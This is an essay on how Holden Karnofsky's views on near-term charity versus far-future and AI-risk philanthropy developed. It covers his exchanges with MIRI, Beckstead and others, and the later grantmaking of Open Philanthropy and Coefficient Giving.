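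Karnofsky's argument from feedback is stronger. Tangible projects show people whether they are succeeding, and organisations that learn this way tend to grow and find better things to do. Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky had suggested that the best thing about donations to GiveWell's top charities was that they had helped GiveWell itself, and Karnofsky replied that this was not luck. But some work on catastrophes also provides feedback. A disease surveillance programme can find out within a few years whether it spots outbreaks early. The benefit to GiveWell also came mostly from its early donors, because its staff learn very little from one more bednet donation.

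Karnofsky also believed that general human empowerment protects against catastrophe. Even if it does, any one donation may have only a tiny effect. In his summary in MIRI's *Existential Risk Strategy Conversation with Holden Karnofsky*, he calls the protection that the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF) provides small compared with the influence Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky hoped to have. But he doubted that an ordinary donor could buy such influence.

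### The dentist who wants to help Africa

Yudkowsky thought it "wildly unreasonable" to expect the charity that saves the most lives per dollar in the short term to also be the best one for the far future. He said the best one was not AMF, but it was not necessarily MIRI either, and it might never have heard of existential risk.

Karnofsky replied that he was making a narrower claim, that someone who has studied short-term charity but not the far future should give to what he understands until he understands the alternative better. He gave the example of a good dentist who knows nothing about Africa but wants to spend next week doing whatever work would most benefit it. Leaving aside earning money to donate, Karnofsky would probably tell him to spend the week working as a dentist. Yudkowsky found the narrower claim vastly more reasonable, though not necessarily true, and asked Karnofsky to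 keep it separate from the broader one.

Karnofsky then conceded that he expected the best giving opportunity to look more like MIRI, or like charter cities (new cities with their own rules), than like AMF. But he didn't know which project it was, and he thought giving to AMF was better than guessing at random. Yudkowsky thought better options could be found, but Karnofsky doubted that a finance or software professional with two hours a year to spend on the question could find them.

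Unlike the dentist, who can't give his week to someone who knows Africa, a donor can give money to someone who has studied the far future. GiveWell's readers already rely on other people's knowledge in this way when they give to fight malaria. The uninformed donor therefore has to decide whom to trust, and Karnofsky said that differences over whom to trust explained much of his disagreement with MIRI's supporters. MIRI lacked the expert endorsements he would have expected if it were right, and the technical people he had met through GiveWell thought its arguments were wrong.

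### Saving the money, and speed against quality

The economist Robin Hanson commented that the July post ignored saving money for later use, an obviously robust way to help the future. Karnofsky answered that he could not write conditions today that would make people spend the money well in a hundred years. At 2% interest, $1,000 becomes about $1 million in 350 years, but he noted that much of the interest may only compensate people for waiting rather than reflect new value. Direct help also compounds. These points make a good argument against a 350-year trust, but a weaker one against saving for ten years while researchers learn more about which causes are best.

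Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, thought Bostrom's main lesson was that actions matter for how they affect the quality of the future, and that speed matters only if it changes that quality. Faster civilian technology fairly clearly improves the next few decades, but it is much less clear that it improves the far future. Karnofsky agreed, though he did not think Bostrom had proved the point. His case for development therefore has to be that it makes the future safer or better, because reaching the same future sooner adds little.

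### Five times the present population

In the emails with Beckstead, Karnofsky suggested valuing the prevention of extinction at about 5N lives, where N is the present population. This is much smaller than Bostrom's number, but Karnofsky thought it led to most of the same conclusions as an astronomical one.

Karnofsky didn't say how he arrived at five, but in January he had explained why value might not keep growing with the number of people. He compared the world to a beautiful painting with dirt on it, the dirt being the suffering that exists now. He very much wanted the painting cleaned, but he was less sure how much he wanted a larger one, and he suspected that the value of extra size would level off. A happy civilisation many times the size of ours might be worth only three times as much as a happy civilisation of seven billion. Diminishing returns that steep are hard to reconcile with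 the argument in Beckstead's dissertation. Yudkowsky objected that longer lives also make the painting larger, and most people want those. Karnofsky replied that he wasn't sure he would value lives a hundred times as long.

Beckstead first thought that refuges would show the difference between the two views. A refuge is a shelter where some people could survive a disaster and later rebuild. On the 5N view, he said, refuges would be "obviously dumb", while on the view in his dissertation they would at least be interesting. Then he ran some numbers. He assumed a population of 10 billion, a 1% risk of doom, and a $1 billion refuge that removes a thousandth of that risk:

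5 × 10 billion × 1% × 1/1,000 = 500,000 life-equivalents

$1 billion / 500,000 = $2,000 per life-equivalent

Beckstead withdrew his claim. He doubted that refuges would work that well, but he had concluded this by looking into them, and the 5N view alone would not have ruled them out.

The choice of multiplier may not change the decision for projects that clearly work, but it almost entirely determines the decision for speculative ones, which Karnofsky distrusted most. Using Beckstead's minimum of 10 billion expected years and valuing each century at 10 billion lives, the same refuge costs a hundredth of a cent per life-equivalent. If it worked a thousand times less well, the cost would rise to $2 million on the 5N view but only to ten cents on Beckstead's figures. One commenter on the exchange preferred a multiplier between 100 and 1,000, which would put the refuge, at its original effectiveness,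 at $100 to $10 per life-equivalent.

### A future that is 1% better

Beckstead also raised trajectory changes, with the toy example that bad management of climate change might leave the future 1% worse forever. If the future would otherwise be good, making all of it 1% better is worth as much as a one-percentage-point cut in the risk of losing it. Karnofsky thought this favoured broad empowerment, which might improve the future without anyone having to identify the danger that would otherwise end it. Beckstead agreed that emphasising trajectory changes shifts some weight towards empowerment.

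Yudkowsky asked how AMF would make the long-term future 1% better. Karnofsky said he hadn't thought about it much, but tentatively answered that an Earth that is 1% better might handle some future upheaval, such as the arrival of very advanced AI, 1% better.

Some rough arithmetic shows how much depends on that guess. A gift of $1 million is about 1.4 parts in 100 million of a $70 trillion world economy. If the gift makes the world better by that fraction, and the whole future better by the same fraction, it is worth about as much as reducing the risk of extinction by 1.4 in 100 million. Beckstead's hypothetical refuge reduces that risk by one in 100 million for each $1 million spent. So bednets could do about as much good as refuges, but only if a small benefit today persists undiminished for as long as civilisation does. Economic growth might preserve some of the benefit, but nobody in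 the exchange gave a reason to expect all of it to survive.

### Cluelessness

Near-term help could also make the far future worse. In a 2016 talk, Wiblin argued that the long-term indirect effects of our actions are very important and very hard to estimate. He favoured targeted work on existential risk, along with promoting peace and wisdom.

In *Cluelessness* (2016), the philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty about an action's unknown effects. Helping someone across the road may change who meets whom and which children are born, but there is no more reason to expect a bad result than a good one, so the possibilities cancel. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness, and a donor can ignore such effects. In complex cluelessness, there are real reasons to expect both good and bad effects, and no clear way to weigh them.

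Bednets fit the second description. How saving children changes the size of a population depends on how parents adjust the number of children they have, and a larger population could help or harm later generations. On the August 2013 call, one speaker noted that some people in the field think parents' response is strong enough to leave the population smaller. Karnofsky said that GiveWell had looked into the question and found the studies "really problematic". Saving a child is a robust benefit, but it doesn't follow that the total effect over thousands of years is robustly good. Recommending bednets for the sake of the far future requires the total effect to be close to robustly good, but Karnofsky also gave a reason that doesn't require this, which is that the far-future arguments may be mistaken.

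Complex cluelessness is also a problem for catastrophe prevention. Greaves and MacAskill argue in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* that it does not defeat their view that far-future effects matter most in the most important decisions. Christian Tarsney is more doubtful in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023), which models how an action's effects become harder to predict over time. He finds that the case for putting the far future first holds up well for someone who simply maximises expected value. On some plausible views of the world, however, that case depends on minuscule probabilities of astronomical payoffs. A donor who limits the weight of shaky arguments, as Karnofsky does, would not choose where to give on that basis.

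## From the blog posts to grants on AI risk

Karnofsky had to choose causes for GiveWell Labs while these arguments were unresolved. On the August 2013 group call, which jefftk transcribed, he said that he would survey many causes first and leave estimates of their long-run effects until near the end.

### Survey first, estimate later

A first look at a cause took about 20 hours. GiveWell's staff talked to two or three experts and asked how bad the problem was, what a donor could do about it and who was already working on it. For a deeper look, they talked to about 30 people over several months. Karnofsky's favourite question was how crowded a cause was with other funders, because the answer mattered a lot and was easy to find.

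He agreed that long-run effects were important, but he doubted that an hour spent studying them would teach him much. Studies of birth rates and economic growth, for example, had never given GiveWell a firm enough reason to drop a charity. The main exception he could think of was the comparison between rich and poor countries, which had led him to abandon his former favourite cause, education in the United States. Cost figures alone had not persuaded him; he had also travelled and talked to a lot of people.

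Christiano had argued in an essay that donors know very little about the long-run effects of poverty relief, growth or better science, and that GiveWell should work harder to understand them because they affect which causes deserve support. Shulman pointed out that the problem arises even within global health, where some programmes mainly raise people's earnings and others mainly change the size of the population. Wiblin wanted half a dozen people to spend a couple of years working publicly on such questions, although he thought they would probably produce few concrete recommendations. Karnofsky said he would be glad to see somebody try, but that GiveWell had better uses for its time.

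Another participant argued that research into which parts of science a donor can influence should run in parallel with research into which parts matter most in the long run, because each would help direct the other. Karnofsky answered that he was already asking scientists which potentially transformative work lacked money. This answers the objection only in part, since a scientist may know what would transform a field without knowing whether that would make the world better.

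Factory farming was the test case. One speaker said that many people in Oxford gave it low priority because it seemed to have few flow-through effects, as helping chickens does not empower anyone who will shape the next century. Karnofsky accepted the reasoning but would not drop the cause. He said that if it offered unusually good opportunities, doing the work well might have benefits nobody could foresee.

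Unforeseen benefits are a weak reason to choose a cause, because almost any cause might have them. But it was probably right to keep looking. Open Philanthropy later made farm animal welfare one of its focus areas, and Karnofsky's *Worldview Diversification* (2016) gives an estimate that campaigns aimed at companies spare more than 200 hens from cages per dollar. That case for helping hens rests on the benefit to the hens themselves, not on flow-through effects.

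### Three catastrophic risks and a new name

In June 2014, *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas* (Berger, 2014) applied the same questions to catastrophes. Alexander Berger, then on GiveWell's staff and now chief executive of Coefficient Giving, first gave most natural dangers a low priority. If humanity had a 10% chance of dying out every 10,000 years, it would have had only about a 4% chance (0.9^30) of surviving the roughly 300,000 years it has existed. NASA had also found 93% of the asteroids big enough to cause a global catastrophe, and none was on course to hit the Earth in the next few centuries.

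History offers no such reassurance about new technology. Nuclear weapons and climate change already had other funders, with American philanthropists spending tens of millions of dollars a year on the first and hundreds of millions on the second. That left three candidates, which Berger ranked in this order:

1. **Biosecurity**, which covers pandemics, biological weapons and dangerous research. The US government spent about $5 billion on it in 2012, but foundations spent very little.
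2. **Geoengineering research and governance**, meaning work on deliberately cooling the planet and on who should be allowed to do it. Berger's team found about $10 million a year of support worldwide.
3. **Artificial intelligence**, on which GiveWell's staff disagreed.

Berger was inclined to defer to the majority of AI researchers, who did not consider powerful autonomous systems a substantial risk, and he expected to spend less on AI than on the other two. Karnofsky added a note saying he found the cause considerably more promising than Berger did. He thought the stakes justified work on AI even if it had a fairly low chance of helping. He wanted to know whether researchers were inactive because they had good reasons not to worry or because few had looked into the risk, and he guessed the latter.

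On 20 August 2014, GiveWell Labs became the Open Philanthropy Project. In *Open Philanthropy Project (formerly GiveWell Labs)*, Karnofsky (2014) explained that GiveWell and Good Ventures ran the project together and wanted a name that belonged to neither. The work was also becoming very different from recommending charities. At first the project was only a brand, and its staff still worked for GiveWell or Good Ventures. The EA Forum's entry on *Open Philanthropy* dates the announcement of its independence to June 2017.

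### Catastrophes short of extinction

Beckstead had by then left Oxford to join the staff. In *The Long-Term Significance of Reducing Global Catastrophic Risks*, Beckstead (2015) disagreed with the many people who cared most about the far future and wanted to work almost entirely on preventing extinction. He thought a disaster that kills hundreds of millions of people might also ruin the long-run future, because civilisation might never fully recover.

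Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance of such a disaster this century and a 0.1% chance of extinction. If civilisation has a 1% chance of never recovering from the lesser disaster, then the disaster and extinction each add 0.1 percentage points to the risk of losing the long-run future. Beckstead did not precisely estimate the chance that civilisation would never recover, but he guessed that the two contributions were roughly similar for almost every risk he knew of.

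Beckstead had few historical cases to learn from. The 1918 influenza pandemic and the two world wars each killed about 5% of humanity or less. The Black Death killed a far larger share, but it came before the rapid progress that a modern disaster might interrupt. Historians also disagree about why that progress happened. Beckstead compared humanity to a sapling whose owner has never raised one and must guess whether it will survive losing 40% of its branches. A disaster might destroy the few places that produce most new science, or leave a dictatorship in charge when dangerous technology arrives.

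The comparison supports caution but doesn't establish a particular probability. If the chance of permanent failure is one in 10,000 rather than one in 100, extinction dominates again in the example above. Beckstead also considered whether a disaster might help by serving as a warning, like the escaped virus in Yudkowsky's example. He replied that such warnings tend to be specific to one kind of disaster. People cite the 1918 pandemic when they argue for preparing for pandemics, but it did much less to prepare anyone for nuclear weapons.

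He acknowledged that AI might be an exception. A pandemic would probably leave survivors in remote places, but a hostile AI could look for people there. Extinction from AI might therefore be about as likely as a lesser AI disaster, such as someone using AI to upset the balance of power between countries.

### Would faster AI be safer?

The following month, in *Differential Technological Development*, Beckstead (2015) discussed the case on which Karnofsky and Muehlhauser had disagreed. Faster progress in AI leaves less time to make it safe. But if AI turns out well, it might protect people from all other dangers, so getting it sooner would mean fewer years of exposure to them.

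Beckstead used a survey from a 2008 conference on catastrophic risk at Oxford. The median participant put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 19%, with 5 percentage points of that coming from AI. That leaves 14 points for everything else. Beckstead spread them evenly over the 85 years from 2015 to 2100 and assumed that safe, advanced AI would reduce them to almost nothing:

14 / 85 ≈ 0.165 percentage points of other risk per year

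0.165 / 5 ≈ 3.3%

So getting AI a year sooner reduces the total risk of extinction unless the lost year of preparation raises AI risk from 5% to more than about 5.165%, a relative increase of 3.3%.

The model doesn't include an estimate of how much a lost year would raise AI risk. Beckstead offered an example in which 20 more years of safety research would cut the risk in half, from 5% to 2.5%. Each lost year then adds 0.125 percentage points of risk on average, which is less than 0.165, so faster AI is slightly safer. If ten years of research achieved the same cut, each lost year would add 0.25 points, and faster AI would be more dangerous. The break-even point is a little over 15 years (2.5 / 0.165).

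It also depends on how AI risk compares with the other risks. In the table below, the middle column gives Beckstead's figures, and the last column extends his example to other ratios.

| AI risk : all other risks | Rise in AI risk that cancels out a one-year speed-up | Faster AI is safer if halving AI risk takes more than |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 : 1 | 11.76% | 4 years |
| 0.3 : 1 | 3.92% | 13 years |
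| 5 : 14 (the survey) | 3.29% | 15 years |
| 1 : 1 | 1.18% | 43 years |
| 3 : 1 | 0.39% | 128 years |
| 10 : 1 | 0.12% | 425 years |

Someone who thinks AI is as dangerous as everything else combined should therefore want it to arrive later, unless safety research is very slow to pay off. Even a small change reverses the 20-year example. If AI risk is 7% instead of 5% and the other risks stay the same, each lost year adds 0.175 points of risk, and faster AI becomes the more dangerous choice.

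Beckstead had little confidence in the survey, whose participants were probably more worried than most people. He also listed ways the model could mislead. Other risks may not be spread evenly over the century. If people learn to build weapons atom by atom in 2060 and AI arrives in 2050, bringing AI forward to 2049 would not reduce the risk from those weapons. AI might not end the danger of nuclear war. Safety research may achieve more in the last years before advanced AI than decades earlier, or it may have diminishing returns. The pace of progress could also change which country develops advanced AI first, and how careful that country is.

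The model includes only extinction, though Beckstead had just argued that lesser catastrophes matter about as much. If including them doubled the 14 points, and safe AI would prevent those catastrophes too, the break-even time in the 20-year example would fall from 15 years to less than eight. But AI could also cause lesser catastrophes, and including those would raise the break-even time again.

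Beckstead concluded only that the net effect was unclear. The Open Philanthropy Project still presumed that economic and technological development is good, as Karnofsky had in 2013, but it was now willing to consider technologies individually.

### How Karnofsky changed his mind

In May 2016, Karnofsky announced in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that AI would be a major priority that year and that senior staff would spend more time on it than on other causes. He was most concerned about what he called transformative AI. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky 2016) defines this roughly as AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He gave it at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. He considered that estimate moderately robust, and was much surer that the chance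 was at least 1%.

Much of this followed the old method. He judged AI by its importance, how few funders were working on it and whether a donor could make progress. He still expected AI to do more good than harm, and he worried that careless publicity could lead to premature regulation. But AI had become a special case because he thought its stakes outweighed the 90% chance that it would not matter within 20 years.

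The main change was in Karnofsky's view of the experts. He published the short version that September in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky 2016), and Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* gives his full account. He had assumed that if a subject was important, somebody with the right credentials would understand it. Since few such people supported MIRI, he inferred that they knew of strong arguments against it. His own best guess had been that future AI would work as a tool that answers questions, not as an agent that pursues goals.

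After Karnofsky moved to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked on AI. Many of their colleagues were uninterested in the risks but had no particular reason for dismissing them. Then Bostrom published *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about the dangers of AI more capable than people. It received a lot of favourable attention, though Karnofsky had expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it. He found the published criticisms unconvincing and saw no researcher make his argument about tools. He concluded that no academic field had real expertise in the subject, and that Bostrom and MIRI's staff had thought about it as much as anyone.

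This removed one of Karnofsky's main reasons for doubting MIRI in 2014. It is a good reason to stop counting the experts' silence against MIRI, but it doesn't show that MIRI was right. He acknowledged that the case was far from settled.

He had also become less insistent on feedback, because reading history persuaded him that people had done a lot of good without it more often than he had thought. Bell Labs and DARPA, the American military's research agency, produced valuable inventions by pursuing distant goals with little competition or accountability. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, reasoned his way to views on slavery and women's rights that now look far ahead of their time. These examples have some of the same weakness as the steam engine example, since historians remember thinkers who turned out to be right. Karnofsky knew this and had looked for famous scientists who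 were badly wrong outside their own fields, finding some, but fewer than he expected.

He still held the position that had started the dispute, rejecting the claim that a donor who cares about future generations can't rationally give to GiveWell's top charities. He thought those charities were a very defensible choice for people with little time to investigate. He also still wanted thorough investigation before any large bet on an argument that merely seemed logical.

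Karnofsky says the published January 2014 conversation with Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky changed his view of MIRI. He had thought its supporters relied on tiny chances of enormous payoffs, but he came to see that MIRI's staff generally argued for probabilities of at least 1% or 10%.

### Dividing the money

Once Karnofsky took AI more seriously, he had to decide whether to spend everything on it. In *Worldview Diversification*, he argued against doing so. A worldview here is a set of debatable beliefs that favours one kind of giving, such as helping the global poor, farm animals or future generations. He proposed putting substantial money behind each worldview that seemed plausible.

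Part of the argument for spreading money across worldviews is that returns diminish. Suppose there are ten worldviews, and a tenth of the budget does five units of good under the best one and one unit under each of the others, but giving the whole budget to any one of them does only twice as much good as giving it a tenth. Then putting everything into the best worldview produces ten units, while splitting the money evenly produces 14.

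But if the best worldview were more than nine times as good as the others, concentrating the budget on it would be better than splitting it. Bostrom's figures imply a vastly larger advantage for the far future. Karnofsky acknowledged that the argument for splitting works only if the worldviews are of broadly similar value. He thought the plausible ones were "in the same ballpark," partly because of something like cluster thinking, so the method he had defended in 2014 was now part of his case against spending the whole budget on the far future. He also cited flow-through effects as one reason any worldview might turn out much better or worse than it looked. Finally, he imagined people with different values making an agreement before they knew which of them would be rich. They might well agree that whoever got the money should spend some of it on what the others cared about.

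He did not think ordinary donors should diversify in this way, because gifts of $100, or even $100,000 a year, are too small to produce diminishing returns.

In a January 2018 update on Open Philanthropy's priorities, Karnofsky quoted his July 2014 post on the far future and said he now gave that view "substantially more weight." He thought there was easily a 10% chance that he would eventually value preventing extinction at least a trillion times as much as the lives it saves today. In the emails with Beckstead, he had suggested a multiplier of five.

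A 10% chance of a trillion averages out to at least 100 billion, and a donor who used that number would give nothing to anyone alive today for their own sake. Karnofsky instead divided the money, expecting to recommend at least half for improving the long-run future and about 10% for "straightforward charity," mostly through GiveWell. Scientific research and policy work would each get at least $50 million a year, though these categories could overlap with the others. The funders of Good Ventures would make the final decision.

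Karnofsky's earlier caution persisted in what he called the near-termist view. One version counts benefits only over about the next 50 years, and another caps the value of future generations at 10 to 100 times the number of people alive today. He also wrote that a version of himself who knew less about AI would distrust a funder that gave nothing to straightforward charity.

Karnofsky's later essays focus on AI. *The Most Important Century*, a series he began in 2021, argues that AI could automate scientific research within decades and speed up technology so much that this century shapes the whole long-run future. In 2014 he had distrusted arguments that relied on predictions about a distant future, but this one relies mostly on predictions about the next few decades. *Rowing, Steering, Anchoring, Equity, Mutiny* (2021) compares the world to a ship. His 2013 posts had mostly defended what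 he here calls rowing, which gets the ship to its current destination faster. Steering finds a better destination, anchoring holds the ship in place, equity makes relations on board fairer, and mutiny challenges who is in charge.

### Coefficient Giving in 2026

Many of the same people stayed involved. Muehlhauser left MIRI and by 2015 was a research analyst at GiveWell. Dario Amodei, who was informally advising Karnofsky on science in 2013, later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy in April 2024 and, according to the podcast Clearer Thinking, now works at Anthropic on its policy for handling the risks of its models. An interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast covered whether he regretted Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI. These connections may well have affected grants, but they aren't evidence that the posts of 2013 and 2014 did. The clearest evidence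 of the posts' influence is in the documents from 2016 and 2018 that cite them.

Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in 2025. That year it increased its total giving by more than half, and Coefficient Giving reports that over $200 million came from donors other than Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives these figures for its commitments:

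| Year | Technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | Biosecurity |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | $30 million |
| 2025 | $351 million | $65 million |
| 2026 | On track for over $1 billion | Over $150 million so far |

In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million to the AI work, about as much as in all of 2025. In 2016 Karnofsky guessed that tens of millions of dollars a year could fund the best opportunities in a cause like AI over the next decade or so, and that giving much more would bring strongly diminishing returns. The field has grown a lot since then, so the estimate may no longer apply. If it does, a tenfold increase in spending would only have doubled the good it does.

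Global health grantmaking has grown too. GiveWell committed $418 million in grants in 2025. In *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026), it says it expects its 2026 total to approach or exceed $1 billion, with help from a $1 billion commitment by Coefficient Giving.

Coefficient Giving now has a programme for economic growth, called Abundance & Growth, and Jeremy Klemin reported in a newsletter in late 2025 that its team had more than doubled. Coefficient Giving has also built a tool for estimating the value of speeding up American technological progress by 5% for a year. *Worldview Diversification*, its current statement of the policy, lists scientific and technological progress as one of four worldviews, beside global health, catastrophic risk and animals. It relies less than the 2016 version did on the worldviews having similar expected value, and more on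 the idea that there may be no common scale for comparing them. A grant for faster growth therefore doesn't have to protect the far future better than a grant for AI safety would, which is the comparison Karnofsky's critics pressed on him in 2013.
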